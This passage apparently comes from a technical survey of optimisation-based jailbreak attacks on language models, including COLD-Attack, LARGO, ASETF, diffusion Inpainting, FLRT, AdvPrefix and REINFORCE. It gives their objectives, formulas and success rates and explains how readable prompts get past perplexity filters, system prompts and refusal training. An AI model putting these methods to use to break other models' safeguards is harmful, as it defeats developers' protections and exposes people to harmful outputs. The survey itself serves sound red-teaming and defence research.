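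AutoDAN-Zhu, using the balance that had worked on the other models, succeeded on 11.3% of the test requests, about the same as GCG's 11.7%. Penalised GCG never succeeded. Zou and colleagues had reported a much higher rate of 84% for GCG, but they had trained on more requests and used a more lenient grader.

Giving the attack objective more weight raised AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate to 35.0%, but it also raised the average perplexity of the suffixes from 225 to 769, compared with 12 on Vicuna. The adaptive balance is limited because some models comply only when the attack bonus is large, and a large bonus overrides natural word choices even where the sentence leaves few options. The average was still under the filter's threshold of 884, but perplexity varied so much between runs that some suffixes probably exceeded it.

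Training on several requests made the results on Llama 2 worse, when it should have improved them. Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug in their code. They also acknowledged that genetic algorithms, including AutoDAN-Liu, could jailbreak Llama 2 with readable prompts when they started from hand-written ones.

That left it unclear whether few readable prompts worked on Llama 2 or AutoDAN was failing to find them. Zhu and colleagues wrote that discovering universal, readable prompts for Llama 2 would point to a limitation of AutoDAN. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, later found low-perplexity universal prompts for Llama 2, using a stronger penalised search that could also lengthen and shorten the text.

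## Searching in continuous space and converting the result to text

GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu keep real tokens in the prompt throughout the search. Their gradients only estimate the effect of swapping a token, so both methods spend most of their computation testing swaps exactly. Other attacks search over continuous vectors, which can be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps, and convert the result to text at the end. This makes the search easier, but the conversion is hard because it can destroy whatever made the vectors work.

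### Vectors that match no word

Someone with white-box access can feed embeddings directly into the model, including vectors that belong to no token in the vocabulary. The loss changes smoothly with the embeddings, so the gradient gives its exact slope at the current point, and a small enough step against the gradient will lower the loss.

A continuous search can also change every position at once, so it doesn't have to pass through the ungrammatical phrases that single-token swaps often produce on the way to a better phrase.

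Some attacks never convert their result to text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) adjusts the embeddings of the request's own tokens and leaves the visible words unchanged. This can reveal weaknesses in an open model, but the attack can't transfer to a commercial chatbot because it doesn't produce a prompt that someone could type.

### What rounding loses

The simplest conversion replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with "sail" at 1 and "oar" at 2, and the search found its lowest loss, 0.1, at 1.4. The nearest token is "sail", but the loss there might be 3, while the loss at "oar" is 1. Rounding would lose most of what the search had gained and pick the worse of the two tokens. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and a suffix has many positions whose rounding errors add up. Rounding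 also treats each position separately, so neighbouring tokens may not form a phrase.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the effectiveness lost when vectors are converted to text the "projection gap", and describes how PEZ tries to avoid it. At every step, PEZ measures the loss at the nearest real tokens, then applies the gradient to the underlying vectors. The loss is therefore always computed on real text, but many updates leave that text unchanged, because a vector has to move some distance before a different token becomes the nearest.

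PEZ did badly in Zou and colleagues' jailbreak tests, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* also found that it underperformed. A later attack, PGD, searches in continuous space and then converts its solution to tokens. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) compared attacks on Llama 3 8B and found that PGD succeeded on 13% of requests and GCG on 70%, so PGD's exact gradient did not make up for the loss in converting its solution to tokens.

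### COLD-Attack: requirements as energies

More successful methods use a language model to do the conversion. Research on controllable text generation looks for text that meets several requirements at once, such as a cheerful tone and certain keywords. In *COLD-Attack*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) noticed that a readable jailbreak is the same problem with one more requirement, that the target model complies, so they adapted an existing method, COLD (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics).

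COLD-Attack represents the text it searches for as a table of scores, T, with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry. Tᵢ(v) is the score of entry v at position i. The softmax, a standard formula, turns each row into probabilities πᵢ(v) that add up to 1. The search changes the scores, which can take any value.

Each requirement becomes an energy, a number that is low when the table meets the requirement. The total is a weighted sum:

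E(T) = λ₁E_att + λ₂E_flu + λ₃E_sim + …

The attack term, E_att, is GCG's loss, calculated from the table instead of from real tokens.

The fluency term compares each row of the table with a language model's prediction for that position:

E_flu = − Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | text before position i) · log πᵢ(v)

Suppose the text so far is "The boat left the", and the language model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.9 and "kitchen" 0.1. If the table's row has the same probabilities, the position adds 0.33 to the energy. If the row swaps them, the position adds 2.08.

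The similarity term keeps a paraphrase close to the original request. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in each text and compares the two averages by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way:

E_sim = − cos(average embedding of the new text, average embedding of the request)

An average ignores word order, so "the boat passed the ship" and "the ship passed the boat" count as identical. The term therefore keeps the vocabulary on topic but doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

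Another term rewards or penalises chosen words, which can add emotional vocabulary or keep typical refusal phrases out of the generated text.

Different combinations of these terms produce three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | What the target model receives | Terms besides attack and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Appended text | Request, then generated text | Penalty on refusal phrases |
| Paraphrase | Generated text only | Similarity to the request |
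| Inserted text | Request, generated text, then a fixed instruction | Penalty on refusal phrases |

In the third kind, the attacker might fix "Write a poem about a boat" at the start and "Write the output as a Twitter post" at the end, and search for a sentence that connects them. AutoDAN-Zhu's readability objective depends only on the text before each token, so it can't account for a fixed ending. COLD-Attack adjusts all positions together and scores the fluency of the whole passage, including the ending.

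### Noisy steps and guided decoding

The search starts from an initial table and repeats one update:

T_new = T − η · (gradient of E at T) + random noise

The number η sets the step size. The middle part moves the scores downhill, and the noise moves them in random directions. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics, after the physicist whose equation describes a particle pushed by a force while molecules collide with it.

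The noise helps the search leave poor solutions where ordinary gradient descent would settle, and it makes separate runs end in different places. When the step size and the noise are properly matched, the process visits each table with a frequency proportional to e^(−E), so it favours tables with low energy. COLD-Attack starts with a lot of noise and reduces it, so its last steps are close to ordinary gradient descent.

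Converting the table to text by taking the highest-scoring token in each row often gives clumsy sentences, because the other terms conflict with the fluency term. COLD-Attack therefore chooses tokens from left to right. At each position, it considers the tokens that a language model rates most likely to come next and picks the one with the highest score in the table.

Suppose the text so far is "in the form of a", and the table gives "keel" a score of 5, "song" 4 and "letter" 2. If the model's list contains "letter", "song" and "story", the procedure picks "song". "Keel" would have fitted the attack better, but it isn't on the list.

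This guided decoding ensures basic local fluency, since every token is among the most likely at its position. It doesn't check the attack loss, so the finished text may be less effective than the table. Guo, Yu and colleagues therefore generated eight texts for each request, sent them all to the target model and had GPT-4 choose the most harmful reply.

### What COLD-Attack achieved

The main experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench, with a separate search for each. The table gives success rates, judged by GPT-4, for appended text, and the perplexity of the Llama 2 prompts, measured with Vicuna 7B. Mistral 7B is another open chatbot.

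| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Perplexity, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 30% | 4% | 4% | – |
| PEZ | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7,307 |
| GBDA | 8% | 18% | 8% | 14,758 |
| GCG | 92% | 42% | 68% | 5,740 |
| Penalised GCG | 70% | 32% | 28% | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 84% | 84% | 68% | 152 |
| COLD-Attack | 86% | 90% | 66% | 25 |

PEZ and GBDA, which also search in continuous space, did worse on Vicuna than the request with no suffix. Their suffixes were apparently noise that made the request harder to answer. COLD-Attack did far better with the same kind of search, which suggests that its additional terms and its decoding matter a great deal.

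On Llama 2, COLD-Attack succeeded on 66% of requests, one request fewer than GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu, which both reached 68%. Its prompts were more fluent, with a perplexity about one sixth of AutoDAN-Zhu's. The result doesn't depend on the small sample, because on all 520 AdvBench requests COLD-Attack's success rate was 67% and its perplexity was 27.

The comparison is not quite even. GCG produced one suffix per request instead of eight. It also stopped as soon as the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, which may be why GPT-4 accepted so few of its results on Mistral. AutoDAN-Zhu did produce eight suffixes, but it scored 1.00 on every model on a measure of overlap between texts, where 1 means the texts repeat each other. COLD-Attack scored between 0.29 and 0.48. AutoDAN-Zhu may therefore have used the same few suffixes for all requests, while COLD-Attack made new ones for each.

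COLD-Attack's paraphrases worked at least as well on Llama 2, with 74% success. When GPT-4 reworded the requests, the success rate was 4%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the result. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, COLD-Attack's paraphrases scored 0.71 and GPT-4's scored 0.75.

In the inserted-text experiments on Llama 2, the attacker's closing instruction specified an emotion, keywords, a format or a style. COLD-Attack got harmful replies to 80–88% of requests, and 64–72% of replies followed the closing instruction. For AutoDAN-Zhu, the ranges were 66–74% and 44–52%. This supports the argument that a search should consider the text on both sides of the insertion.

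After the paper was accepted, users of the published code pointed out that the experiments had left out the system prompt. Guo, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe and respectful. COLD-Attack's success rate fell from 66% to 38%, still higher than AutoDAN-Liu's 32% and AutoDAN-Zhu's 18%.

They attribute this to the conversion to text. COLD-Attack has to satisfy several terms at once, so it never brings the attack loss as low as GCG does, and overcoming a system prompt seems to require a very low loss. They kept each row of the table close to a single token throughout the search. Mixing several tokens at each position would have lowered the loss further, but text can't contain such mixtures, so the loss would have risen again after decoding. They suggested adding a GCG-like step that tests real tokens.

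Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, ran COLD-Attack on newer models. On Llama 3 8B, with its default settings, COLD-Attack succeeded on 52% of 100 AdvBench requests according to one grader and 44% according to the other. Their own attack also adjusts a table of scores, but without a fixed target opening. It first alters the scores of the model's reply until a safety classifier rates the reply unsafe, then alters the suffix to move the model's output towards that reply. The same graders put this attack's success rate at 95% and 97%.

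This attack has no fluency term, and it converts its result to text by taking the highest-scoring token at each position, a method that COLD-Attack had found too clumsy. A perplexity filter still failed to reduce the attack's success. Suffixes that pass the filter aren't necessarily readable to a person, so the result is better evidence for searching in continuous space than for readable prompts.

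### LARGO: the model writes the suffix

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, leave fluency out of the search entirely. Their method repeats three steps.

1. Starting from a row of vectors placed after the request, gradient descent lowers GCG's loss.
2. The vectors go into a new message to the same model, set up so that the model summarises what the message says. The model's answer becomes the suffix.
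3. The suffix goes after the original request as ordinary text. If the model still refuses, the embeddings of the suffix's tokens become the starting point for the next round.

The second step relies on earlier interpretability research, which found that a model can often describe in words a vector taken from its own internal layers. The suffix is fluent because the model writes it like any other reply. However, the suffix only describes the vectors, and the second step does not ensure that it has the same effect as they do. The third step is therefore essential because it tests the actual words and, if they fail, restarts the search from readable text. Successful runs took 6.4 rounds on average.

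Li, Wang and Mao took 200 requests from AdvBench and 200 from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained a keyword from the request and no refusal phrase. Phi-3 is a small open model from Microsoft. The AutoDAN in their comparison is AutoDAN-Liu, the genetic algorithm, not AutoDAN-Zhu.

| Model | Requests from | GCG | AutoDAN-Liu | LARGO | LARGO's perplexity |
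|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 39% | 18% | 42% | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B | JailbreakBench | 38.5% | 21% | 56% | 46 |
| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 20% | 7% | 51% | 26 |
| Llama 2 13B | JailbreakBench | 24% | 16% | 58% | 34 |
| Phi-3 4B | AdvBench | 54.5% | 76% | 79% | 54 |
| Phi-3 4B | JailbreakBench | 64% | 70.5% | 86% | 54 |

LARGO came first in every row, but by very different margins. On Llama 2 7B with AdvBench, it beat GCG by six requests out of 200. Under StrongREJECT, a grader that uses GPT-4 to judge whether a reply is specific and convincing, the two rates fell to 28% and 25.5%. LARGO's lead on Llama 2 13B was much larger. The baselines had the same number of search iterations as LARGO, but each LARGO iteration contains a whole run of gradient descent, so the amount of computation may not have been equal. The size of the second sample is also puzzling, because JailbreakBench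 contains only 100 harmful requests, according to *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*.

LARGO's suffixes usually read like ordinary paragraphs on subjects unrelated to the request. To test whether any irrelevant paragraph would confuse a model into complying, Li, Wang and Mao had the models put random vectors into words. The resulting texts were also readable, but they succeeded on only 2% of AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B, 2.5% on Llama 2 13B and 5.5% on Phi-3.

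If the control tried only one random text per request, part of that difference comes from repetition, since LARGO could test up to fifteen suffixes. At the control's success rates of 2% and 5.5%, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once 26% and 57% of the time. LARGO's rates of 42% and 79% are still higher, so the optimisation seems to contribute something.

On Llama 2 7B, lengthening the suffix from 50 to 300 tokens raised the success rate from 13% to 65%, and the text remained fluent. COLD-Attack's suffixes had only 20 tokens, which is one reason not to compare the two methods' success rates directly.

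LARGO can also search for a universal suffix. Suffixes trained on ten requests worked on 20% to 22% of 200 other requests, compared with 5.5% to 9.5% for GCG.

### Translating with a second model

LARGO uses the target model itself to convert the vectors into text. The Adversarial Suffix Embedding Translation Framework, or ASETF (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), trains a separate model for this step, which the paper describes as translation.

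The training data consisted of pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences. The translator, based on the open model GPT-J, received the first sentence as ordinary text and the second as a sequence of embeddings from the target model, and was trained to write out the second sentence. After training, it received a harmful request in place of the first sentence and the optimised suffix vectors in place of the second. Because it had learned from consecutive sentences, its output tended to fit the request.

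Optimised vectors differ from anything in Wikipedia, and Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatch from both sides. During training they added random noise to the embeddings, so that the translator learned to map every vector near a sentence's embeddings to that sentence. During the search they added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which grows when the suffix vectors, φ, are distributed differently from a sample of real embeddings, x:

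MMD = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, φ) + average k(φ, φ′)

Here k measures how close two vectors are, and falls from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart. If the suffix vectors are spread out like real embeddings, the three averages are about equal and cancel. If the suffix vectors drift away from the real embeddings, the middle average shrinks and the penalty grows.

| Version, on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success | Perplexity |
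|---|---|---|
| Full ASETF | 74% | 33 |
| Without the penalty on the vectors | 57% | 88 |
| Without noise in training | 69% | 49 |
| Without the first sentence as context | 73% | 73 |
| Random tokens as a suffix | 13% | 1,127 |

The penalty on the vectors made the largest difference to both success and fluency. Keeping the search close to real embeddings evidently helps, even if the loss at the vectors themselves is a little higher. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was harmful but not whether it answered the request, so the success rates are probably too high. With the same grader, GCG reached 61% and AutoDAN-Zhu 63%.

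Wang and colleagues also found that the attack tended to fail when the translator followed the meaning of the request too closely, and that the text became incoherent when the translator followed the vectors too closely. ASETF has no setting that controls this balance, unlike AutoDAN-Zhu and COLD-Attack, which have explicit weights for it.

The Adversarial Prompt Translator uses no vectors and requires no training. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) start with a gibberish suffix from an improved version of GCG. They tell an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, what effect the suffix has, ask it to guess what the fragments mean, and then ask it to rewrite the request and suffix together as a natural paragraph. If the suffix for the boat poem contained "rhyme}( nautical single paragraf", the result might be "Please write one rhyming paragraph about a boat, using nautical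 words."

Translating the gibberish prompts lowered their average perplexity from about 2,000 to about 14 and raised their success on models the attackers couldn't inspect. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection with its own automatic grader, the translated prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across seven commercial models from the GPT and Claude 3 families. The gibberish prompts succeeded 42.6% of the time, and the plain requests 9.6%. Each request had up to ten attempts.

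Only part of this success came from translating the suffix. The basic method reached 61.8%. Joining a second gibberish suffix to the first raised the rate to 68.3%, and rewording the request before the translation raised it to 81.8%. The interpretation step accounted for five percentage points of the final rate. Li, Yang and colleagues had chosen their main suffix because its translations did best on HarmBench against GPT-4o mini, one of the seven models in the final test, so the average is somewhat inflated.

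Two comparisons suggest that the gibberish still contributed. In TAP, an attack that does not use gradients, the same Llama model rewrote requests based on the target's replies, and it averaged 46.5%. Li, Yang and colleagues also added two writing-style instructions from the interpretations to an existing hand-written jailbreak, without any suffix, and its success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 60.5% to 73.5%. The interpretations apparently contained something useful, whether or not it was what made the original suffix work.

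### What each conversion preserves

GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu measure the loss on the exact text they produce, so they don't degrade the result in a final conversion. In COLD-Attack, LARGO and the two translators, the text that reaches the model differs from what the search optimised, so each needs some way to limit how much the conversion degrades the result.

| Method | What makes the text fluent | What limits the loss in conversion |
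|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Nothing | Measures the loss at real tokens throughout |
| COLD-Attack | Fluency term, and a choice among likely tokens only | Generates several texts and keeps the best |
| LARGO | The target model writes the text | Tests each text and restarts from it |
| ASETF | A trained translator writes the text | Keeps vectors near real embeddings |
| Adversarial Prompt Translator | An ordinary language model writes the text | Tries up to ten versions |

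None of these methods guarantees success. Giving the language model more freedom makes the text more natural, but it also makes the method depend more on trial and error. COLD-Attack controls fluency only one token at a time, whereas a model that writes a whole paragraph can plan its sentences.

Another way to lose less in conversion would be to look for vectors whose neighbours also work. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its search starts from the embeddings of an existing jailbreak prompt and rewards compliant openings over refusals. One version also subtracts a term proportional to the size of the gradient, which favours flat regions, where a small change in the vectors hardly affects the score. After conversion to text, this version succeeded about five percentage points more often than the same search without the term. Wu and colleagues wanted to map where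 models switch between refusing and complying, and did not present the term as a remedy for rounding. It could still reduce the loss from rounding, because conversion also changes the vectors, though not always by a small amount.

### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

An ordinary language model gives the probability of a reply for a given prompt. An attacker starts with a desired reply and needs a prompt for it. When its two weights are equal, AutoDAN-Zhu uses Bayes' rule to approximate sampling such a prompt, token by token. A diffusion language model can sample the prompt more directly. It starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Because it learns to do this from whole texts, it can fill in a prompt from the reply that follows it.

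*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* turns this into an attack called Inpainting. The attacker fixes the desired reply, for example "Sure, here is a poem about a boat", leaves the prompt blank and has the diffusion model fill it in. The procedure restores the fixed reply at each step, so only the prompt changes. The attack doesn't use gradients, convert a result from continuous space to text, or need access to the target's weights. The prompts have about the same perplexity as ordinary user messages.

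Most samples will fail, so the attack relies on numbers. If a share α of the prompts works on the target, the chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds is

1 − (1 − α)^N

If one prompt in a thousand works, trying 2,000 prompts per request gives an 86% success rate. The experiments on open models used 2,000 prompts per request, and Inpainting succeeded on all 100 JailbreakBench requests with Llama 3 8B. On three versions of that model with extra training against attacks, its success rate was 88% to 100%, compared with 1% to 20% for GCG.

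The test on ChatGPT-5, a commercial model released in 2025, allowed 100 prompts per request. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, random changes to the request's characters on 13%, and transferred GCG prompts on 4%. If all requests were equally hard, a 53% success rate would mean that about one inpainting prompt in 130 worked.

The attack needs a base model, which has learned from general text but has not been trained further to answer questions. Diffusion models with that further training were poor at inferring a prompt from a reply, so the paper suggests that developers release only the further-trained versions. Training a target model on Inpainting's prompts also substantially reduced the attack's success.

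Diffusion models can work with gradients too. *DiffusionAttacker* (2024), from the group behind ASETF, trains one to rewrite harmful requests, guided by the target's internal states. On Vicuna, its success rate was 79% by the stricter of two graders, at a perplexity of about 36. But it needs white-box access and new training for each target. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), concludes that Inpainting is now a baseline that takes very little compute, and that any new diffusion-based attack on language models has to be distinguished from it.

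## Where the two objectives fail: forced openings and low-perplexity nonsense

Most of the attacks described so far increase the probability of a compliant opening and the predictability of the prompt. These objectives only approximate what an attacker wants, because a reply can open compliantly and then refuse, and a predictable prompt can be nonsense. A strong search often produces such replies and prompts because they are an easy way to score well, though a weak one may never get far enough for this to matter.

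Thompson and Sklar ran into both problems while developing FLRT (Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming), and they changed both objectives in response.

### Openings that lead nowhere

Suppose the chatbot that refuses to write poems about boats replies, "Sure, here is a poem about a boat, but I must tell you that I can't write poems about boats." GCG's loss covers only the words up to "a boat", so it can be close to zero even though the attack has failed. Thompson and Sklar saw replies like this from Llama 2 and Phi-3, which both have strong refusal training. They found that the search often put part of the target opening into the prompt, and the model then repeated it. This lowered the loss without changing how the model treated the request.

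The probability of an opening is a sum over every way the reply could continue:

p(opening | prompt) = Σ p(opening, then c | prompt), summed over all continuations c

A refusal or a joke can also follow the forced opening. Suppose one prompt produces the opening 90% of the time, but a poem follows in only 5% of those cases. A second prompt produces the opening 30% of the time, and a poem follows in 80% of those cases. The first prompt yields a poem in 4.5% of replies and the second in 24%, yet GCG ranks the first higher because its loss is 0.11, compared with 1.20 for the second.

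Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call such an objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score doesn't always mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect search can fail. In one of their examples, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly.

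In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how common the problem is. They sorted failed attacks into direct refusals, incomplete replies (which give little beyond the opening) and unfaithful replies (which drift off topic or turn the request into a joke). The table shows the results for GCG with the standard opening on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
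|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attacks succeed at similar rates on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 but fail in different ways. Llama 2 usually refuses at once. Gemma 2 rarely does, and most of its replies start as the attacker wants but don't continue that way.

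The researchers also labelled 800 replies by hand and compared the labels with each attack's final loss. Attacks with lower losses led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and more than 80% still failed. The researchers then skipped the search and wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which has the same effect as a loss of zero. This eliminated direct refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. The opening alone is therefore not enough, although the test doesn't exactly reproduce a successful attack, because a real suffix could also influence the rest of the reply.

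Zhu, Amos and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to recover after this particular opening, which had become the standard target in published attacks.

### Matching a copy that does not refuse

FLRT keeps the target opening for the first few tokens. For the rest of the reply, it compares the target model with a version of the same model that doesn't refuse. Some developers already keep such a version internally, trained only to be helpful.

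The reference copy receives the plain request and writes the beginning of an answer, t₁ … t_K. The target receives the request with the adversarial text around it. At each position in the answer, both models predict the next token, and the search tries to bring the target's prediction closer to the reference copy's:

L_match = − (1/K) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_ref(v | request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) · log p_target(v | full prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

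Suppose both models have just produced "Sure, here is a poem about a boat". For the first word of the poem, the reference copy gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" 0.4. If the target gives the same probabilities, this position adds 0.67 to the sum. If the target is about to refuse, it might give "but" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, and the position adds 4.61. A refusal after the opening therefore raises the loss, whereas GCG's loss would not change.

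This objective is also less rigid than a fixed text, since the target can keep both "The" and "A" as options. The answer comes from a copy of the target, so its wording is likely to suit the target. Wording can matter a great deal. In one example from Thompson and Sklar, the probability that Llama 3 8B would begin its reply with "Here" was about 4 in a million, compared with about 8 in a quadrillion for "Sure". Because the loss is logarithmic, it starts about 20 units higher for "Sure".

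FLRT also stops rewarding a token once its probability is fairly high. Without this limit, the search could keep optimising an opening that the model already produces reliably.

A second version of the objective matches the numbers inside one of the model's layers instead of its predictions. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* proposes a related objective that requires no target text. It uses a "refusal direction", which interpretability researchers can identify and along which a model's internal state tends to move when it refuses. The loss is the square of the state's component along this direction. This is meant to generalise better than one fixed opening because the direction is derived from many requests.

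### Choosing better openings

Zhu, Amos and colleagues question whether matching a reference copy is practical. There may be no prompt that makes the target behave like the copy, and then the loss can't fall far. If the copy's answers vary a lot, matching it may also require many sample answers. They keep the forced opening but choose it more carefully for each model and request.

Their method generates many candidate openings and scores them on two criteria. One is how often the model goes on to give a full answer when the opening is already in place. The other is how likely the opening is before the search begins. The criteria conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is harder to elicit, so the method takes a weighted sum. It can also use several openings at once, with the loss

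L = − log Σ p(y | prompt), summed over the chosen openings y

This rewards the search for producing any of them.

The researchers tried single chosen openings with GCG and with AutoDAN-Zhu, using each attack to generate the whole prompt instead of a suffix. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | GCG, standard opening | GCG, chosen opening | AutoDAN-Zhu, standard opening | AutoDAN-Zhu, chosen opening |
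|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.1% | 72.6% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 79.5% | 5.2% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.4% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 36.0% |

Success rose in every case, but by very different amounts. On Llama 3, changing only the target opening took AutoDAN-Zhu from almost useless to nearly as effective as GCG. An observer who saw only the results with the standard opening could easily have concluded that Llama 3 resists readable prompts.

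A better opening also helped AutoDAN-Zhu on Llama 2, but GCG did far better with the same kind of opening, even though GCG's prompts were a fifth as long. The rigid target therefore explains only part of AutoDAN-Zhu's weakness there.

The same grader helped choose the openings and judge the final replies, which could favour AdvPrefix, but the researchers report that the relative gains also held with three other graders. The gains depend on a long enough search. When Huang and colleagues limited each attack on Llama 3 to a short run, AdvPrefix succeeded on 17% of AdvBench requests and GCG on 24%, according to HarmBench's grader. At default settings, AdvPrefix reached 74% and GCG 41%.

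Another remedy is to penalise the refusal directly. *TAO-Attack* (2026) collects refusals that the target model has actually produced and adds one of them, r, to the loss:

L = − log p(opening | prompt) + α · log p(r | prompt, opening)

The second term raises the loss when the model is likely to refuse after the opening. It does not penalise replies that drift off topic or turn into jokes. According to *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), TAO-Attack also penalises replies that only appear harmful, but its first stage still relies on the forced opening.

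### Scoring the reply itself

A more direct approach is to let the target model answer and have a grader score the answer. The difficulty is that the answer consists of whole tokens, so the search can't follow a gradient from the grader's score back to the prompt. Geisler and colleagues get around this with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. It takes several replies to the current prompt and gives each a weight:

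weight = score of this reply − average score of the other replies

Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for how much of a boat poem they contain, which gives them weights of 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The search changes the prompt to make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. An aligned model rarely complies early in the search, which would leave the method with nothing to reward, so the set of replies also includes the standard compliant opening as a hint.

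With this objective, GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. Like GCG's usual suffixes, these prompts are gibberish.

In a further experiment on Llama 3, the new objective worked about as well when it was used only in GCG's exact test and the old objective still produced the gradient shortlist. Even random swaps, selected using the new objective, clearly beat ordinary GCG. In this setting, using the right objective in the exact test mattered more than having a good gradient.

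Wu, Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of the objective in ECHO, a search that uses no gradients. It changes a few words of the request at a time, sends each version to the target, and scores the reply with a small model trained to rate harmfulness. On 100 requests to Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 59% of the time. When the researchers replaced the harmfulness score with the probability of a compliant opening and kept everything else the same, success fell to 8%.

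The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the opening was only "Sure, here is", without the restated request that Zou and colleagues had added to stop a model from changing the subject. The result still agrees with the others in direction. ECHO's prompts transferred poorly to GPT-5.4, a recent commercial model, with a 10% success rate.

A grader is also a proxy, and a search can exploit its mistakes. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their grader's faults carry over into the objective, though they saw no systematic problem in the examples they checked. For ECHO, two people rated 200 replies without seeing any automatic scores and judged 70.5% and 72.5% of the attacks successful. HarmBench's grader, which the search had not used, judged 71% successful. Graders agree less about the attack by Huang and colleagues, which uses a safety classifier to guide its search. Its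 success rate of at least 95% on Llama 3 fell to 82%, 56% and 64% when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, respectively, judged the replies. It still beat the other attacks tested under all three judges.

### When the most predictable text is nonsense

FLRT's first readability objective was ordinary perplexity, measured by the target model. Thompson and Sklar found that the search produced unreadable prompts that still had low perplexity. Some repeated a single token dozens of times, and others were nonsense to which the target model assigned high probability. The paper includes one such nonsense prompt with a perplexity of only 17.6.

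Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model assigns a high probability to a word that has just appeared several times in a row. In a text that repeats "boat" forty times, the first "boat" might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the second 1 in 100, the third 1 in 2, and each of the rest 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 1.5, far below the 10 of the plain sentence in the earlier examples.

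Researchers knew that high-probability text can differ from human writing before anyone used perplexity in jailbreaks. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares human writing with text that a program chose for its high probability. The human writing was much less predictable, word for word, and rarely fell into loops, even though the model gave loops a high probability. The paper suggests that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep using informative words, which are harder to predict. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found a milder bias towards repetition. A model's predicted next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token that the human author wrote.

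Perplexity is therefore a reasonable test of readability only within a range. Text with very high perplexity is usually gibberish. As perplexity falls, text becomes more ordinary up to a point, and then more repetitive. A search that always favours lower perplexity will end up with repetitive text unless something stops it. AutoDAN-Zhu's random draws give it some protection against this.

### Several models and a penalty for repetition

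Thompson and Sklar thought ratings by humans or a language model would measure readability best, but considered both too expensive to use inside a search. They modified the perplexity objective instead.

They averaged the log-perplexity over two or three models to penalise nonsense that has low perplexity under only one. Suppose a garbled string has a perplexity of 15 under the target model and 4,000 under a second model. Averaging the logarithms gives a combined perplexity of about 245. A plain sentence with perplexities of 30 and 40 gets about 35. A garbled string needs low perplexity under every model to score well, and such strings are much rarer.

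Averaging can't prevent repetition, because every language model finds it predictable. FLRT therefore has a separate penalty, which counts how often each token occurs:

L_rep = (1/M) Σᵥ (nᵥ − 1)^1.5, summed over the different tokens v in the prompt

Here nᵥ is the number of times token v occurs and M is the length of the prompt. A token that occurs twice adds 1 to the sum, one that occurs five times adds 8, and one that occurs ten times adds 27. Because of the exponent, each further repetition adds more than the last. Thompson and Sklar set the strength of the penalty so that repeating a token would normally increase the penalty by more than it reduced perplexity. The formula treats all tokens alike, so it also penalises repeated uses of "the" and "a", which are common in ordinary English. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge this and suggest correcting for how common each token is.

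The complete objective is the sum of the four parts:

L = L_opening + L_match + average over models of (a · L_perplexity + b · L_rep)

The weights a and b set how much readability counts. Both readability terms are averages over the whole prompt, and they don't measure whether its end relates to its beginning.

### Patches of different languages

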